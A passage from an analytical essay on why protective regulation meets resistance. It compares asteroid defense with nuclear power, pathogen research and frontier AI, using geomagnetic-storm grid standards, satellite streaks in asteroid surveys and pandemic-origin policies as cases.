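FERC approved the main standard in *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016). It requires utilities to calculate every five years how a storm expected once a century would affect their high-voltage systems. The benchmark storm produces an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre, adjusted for latitude and local ground conductivity. At the full value, a 200-kilometre line would experience 1,600 volts. Utilities whose systems would fail the test must plan improvements.

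FERC also told NERC to make the standard stricter. The benchmark relied only on measurements averaged over wide areas, which can hide local peaks, and utilities had no firm deadlines for fixing what they found. FERC wanted plans within a year, changes in procedures within two more years and new hardware within four.

Critics attacked the standard from both sides. The Foundation for Resilient Societies, an outside group, argued for stronger protection in *Electric Reliability Standards for Solar Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2015), but in *Order No. 830-A* (2017) FERC declined to reconsider its decision. Five trade groups thought FERC was asking for too much. According to NRECA's *Comments on FERC Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard*, they supported a revised version but asked FERC not to require further work on local effects until utilities had more experience. FERC (2018) approved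 that version but still ordered the further work, including fixing weaknesses revealed by a second, more local test. It also agreed to let utilities apply for more time.

Nobody gains from a solar storm, so the argument was about the evidence and the cost. FERC valued the damage from a four-day blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion, according to American Security Project's *NERC Geomagnetic Disturbance Events (GMD) Reliability Standards*. If a storm has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $7 billion blackout, preventing it is worth $70 million a year. Suppose 1,000 transformers each need a $500,000 device to block the currents. The devices would cost $500 million and pay for themselves in about seven years, but only if the storm would have caused the blackout and the devices would have stopped it. The trade groups could reasonably want better evidence on both points.

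According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Transmission GMD Reliability Standard* (2016), FERC affirmed that utilities could recover their prudent spending from customers, which may be why they accepted the basic standard. But one of the five groups represented large industrial customers, who would pay through their bills. Three others represented utilities that belong to their customers or to local governments and have no private shareholders. The resistance therefore came from organisations that would have to do the work or pay for it, whether or not they were run for profit. It was also much milder than the fights over reactors and AI, and FERC got most of what it wanted.

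### Satellites in the way of asteroid surveys

Satellites in low orbit reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks in telescope images. NASA (2022) warned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' radio frequencies, about SpaceX's plan for some 30,000 more Starlink internet satellites. NASA estimated that one of these satellites would appear in every asteroid survey image and make part of it unusable.

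Starlink satellites have had a small measured effect on one Californian telescope survey whose data NASA also uses to look for asteroids. Mróz, Otarola and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the SpaceX Starlink Satellites on the Zwicky Transient Facility Survey*, searched nearly two years of the survey's images and found 5,301 Starlink streaks. The share of twilight images with a streak rose from under 0.5 percent in late 2019 to 18 percent in August 2021, but each streak covered only about 0.04 percent of an image. They estimate that even with 42,000 satellites in orbit, the survey would lose about 0.2 percent of the pixels in its twilight images.

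In *Impact of satellite constellations to near-Earth object survey at NASA* (2024), Kelly Fast, who manages NASA's asteroid search, reported that satellite constellations had little impact on ground-based surveys. Surveys photograph each patch of sky several times, so an asteroid hidden by a satellite streak in one image is rarely hidden in all of them. Most near-Earth asteroids are also easiest to find in a fully dark sky, when fewer satellites catch the sunlight. Some telescopes that do other work fare worse. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026) cites observations from the SPHEREx space telescope, in which 73 percent of exposures contained satellite trails, and warns that streaks are hard to remove from surveys that record spectra.

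Much larger constellations could do more harm to asteroid surveys. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the FCC approved one million SpaceX satellites as orbital data centers on November 25, 2026, and said that any effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society complained that no other licensing agency could consider those effects.

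Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, simulated the effect of a million such satellites on a new telescope in Chile that is about to survey the whole southern sky. Streaks would appear in about 20 percent of its exposures on average and up to 80 percent on the worst nights. Near twilight the telescope would typically lose 5 to 10 percent of its pixels. It usually needs six observations to identify a new object in the solar system. If each twilight observation has a 7 percent chance of falling on lost pixels, the chance that all six succeed is 65 percent (0.93⁶). The telescope would miss fewer objects than this suggests, because it would often get more than six chances to observe them.

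SpaceX has to launch only a tenth of the satellites by November 2035, when the telescope's ten-year survey will be nearly over, though the company may launch them faster. At that size, the simulated twilight loss is 2.3 percent of pixels, and the same calculation gives 87 percent. The European Southern Observatory's *Beyond the limit* recommends a ceiling of 100,000 satellites, all too faint to see with the naked eye. NEO Surveyor should avoid the problem entirely, because it will work about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth.

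### What an owner can contribute

When astronomers complained about Starlink, SpaceX redesigned the satellites with visors to block sunlight. Mróz and colleagues found that the redesigned satellites were 4.6 times fainter. Having an owner helps in such cases because the owner has money, understands the equipment and can change it.

The owner of a technology can also be made to pay for damage, whereas a country hit by an asteroid has nobody to sue. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million under a treaty that makes countries liable for damage from objects they launch, and the Soviet Union paid half.

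Liability improves safety most when the owner can pay for the damage, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. An owner's knowledge is useful only if outsiders can get it, and tobacco companies kept theirs secret for decades. So having an owner probably helps with ordinary accidents. But for global catastrophes, the owner's reasons to resist limits grow with its profits, while its reasons to be careful stop growing once it could lose everything it owns.

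### Too many explanations for too few cases

Asteroid impacts differ from the three technologies in at least five ways. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| | Asteroid impacts | Nuclear power | Pathogen research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised beneficiaries | None | Utilities, builders, governments | Researchers and their funders | Developers, investors, governments |
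| Odds of disaster | Calculable | Roughly estimated | Estimates differ enormously | Unknown |
| Cost of protection | A few billion dollars | Dearer or fewer reactors | Lost research | Small for audits, very large for a halt |
| International rivalry | Little | Strong where weapons are involved | Some | Strong |
| Benefits to the public | None | Electricity | Possible warnings and vaccines | Widely used products, possible cures |

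Any of these differences could explain why asteroids cause so little conflict. People who agree on the odds have less to argue about, and a telescope costs much less than closing an industry. A country that deflects an asteroid does not fall behind a rival by doing so. And if a technology has real and widely shared benefits, millions of satisfied users may defend it, and its defenders may sometimes be right.

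Suppose resistance to protection scores 1 out of 10 for asteroids and 9 for AI. Organised beneficiaries could account for the whole eight-point gap, or beneficiaries, uncertain odds, cost and rivalry could account for two points each. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, a problem statisticians call confounding. Adding nuclear power and pathogen research helps little, because they differ from asteroids in most of the same ways. A formula with a starting level and a separate weight for each of the five differences has six unknowns, and four cases give only four equations, so many different sets of weights would fit.

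Comparing the technologies helps a little in answering this question. Virologists delayed limits on their work for years without a rich industry behind them, so large profits cannot be necessary for delay. But their case does not show how much the other four differences matter.

### The same virus from a farm or a laboratory

A better test would hold the danger fixed and change only who gains from the activity or who bears the burden of protection. Pandemics come close to allowing this, because the same virus would kill the same number of people whether it came from a farmed animal or a laboratory, but the precautions against each route burden different people.

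| | Taxpayers pay for protection | One group bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural origin** | Monitoring for new diseases | A ban on selling or farming wild animals |
| **Laboratory origin** | Government money for safer laboratories | A ban on risky experiments |

If the amount of organised resistance depends on the source of the danger, the measures in the bottom row should meet more resistance than those in the top row. If it depends on how the costs are distributed, the measures in the right-hand column should meet more than those in the left.

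The available evidence favours the second answer. Monitoring for new diseases is short of money but has few opponents. American microbiologists objected to the ban on risky experiments, while the strategy chief of their professional society asked the government to invest in safer facilities. On the natural side, China banned eating most wild land animals in February 2020, soon after COVID-19 appeared. A report for the Chinese Academy of Engineering had valued the country's wildlife farming at about 520 billion yuan a year, roughly three quarters of it from fur. The ban did not cover fur farming, although mink and raccoon dogs can catch the virus. Officials may have thought that fur was less dangerous than food markets, but one would also expect the exemption if the largest business had the most influence.

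The comparison is still loose, because China and the United States make policy very differently, and a ban costs more than a monitoring programme and burdens different people. A cleaner study would show legislators or voters the same pandemic with the same total cost of prevention, and vary only where the virus came from and who had to pay. Such a study could measure opinions more easily than lobbying, so researchers would also need records of real campaigns over comparable rules.

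### Who would bear the cost of protection?

Protection meets organised resistance when it would take a lot from a group that can defend itself. This is more accurate than the original claim that hazards are harder to restrain when someone profits from them. For produced hazards the two claims usually agree, because limiting an activity takes something from the people who benefit from it.

The two versions lead to different predictions in a few cases, and those cases favour the second. Electricity companies gained nothing from solar storms but still opposed some of the rules. The American weapons laboratories gained a great deal from nuclear testing, but their opposition to a test ban softened when the government offered to pay for an alternative. The second version also accounts for two of the rival explanations, since an expensive precaution or a strong foreign competitor increases what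 someone would lose through restraint. It does not account for uncertain odds or widely shared benefits, which may well matter independently.

Beneficiaries still matter because protective measures would so often cost them money. They can use their profits to fund a campaign against those measures, and the benefits they provide win them allies. But a group can have reason to oppose protection without profiting from the danger. If regulators limit the number or brightness of satellites to protect asteroid surveys, satellite operators may become the first rich and determined opponents of planetary defense.
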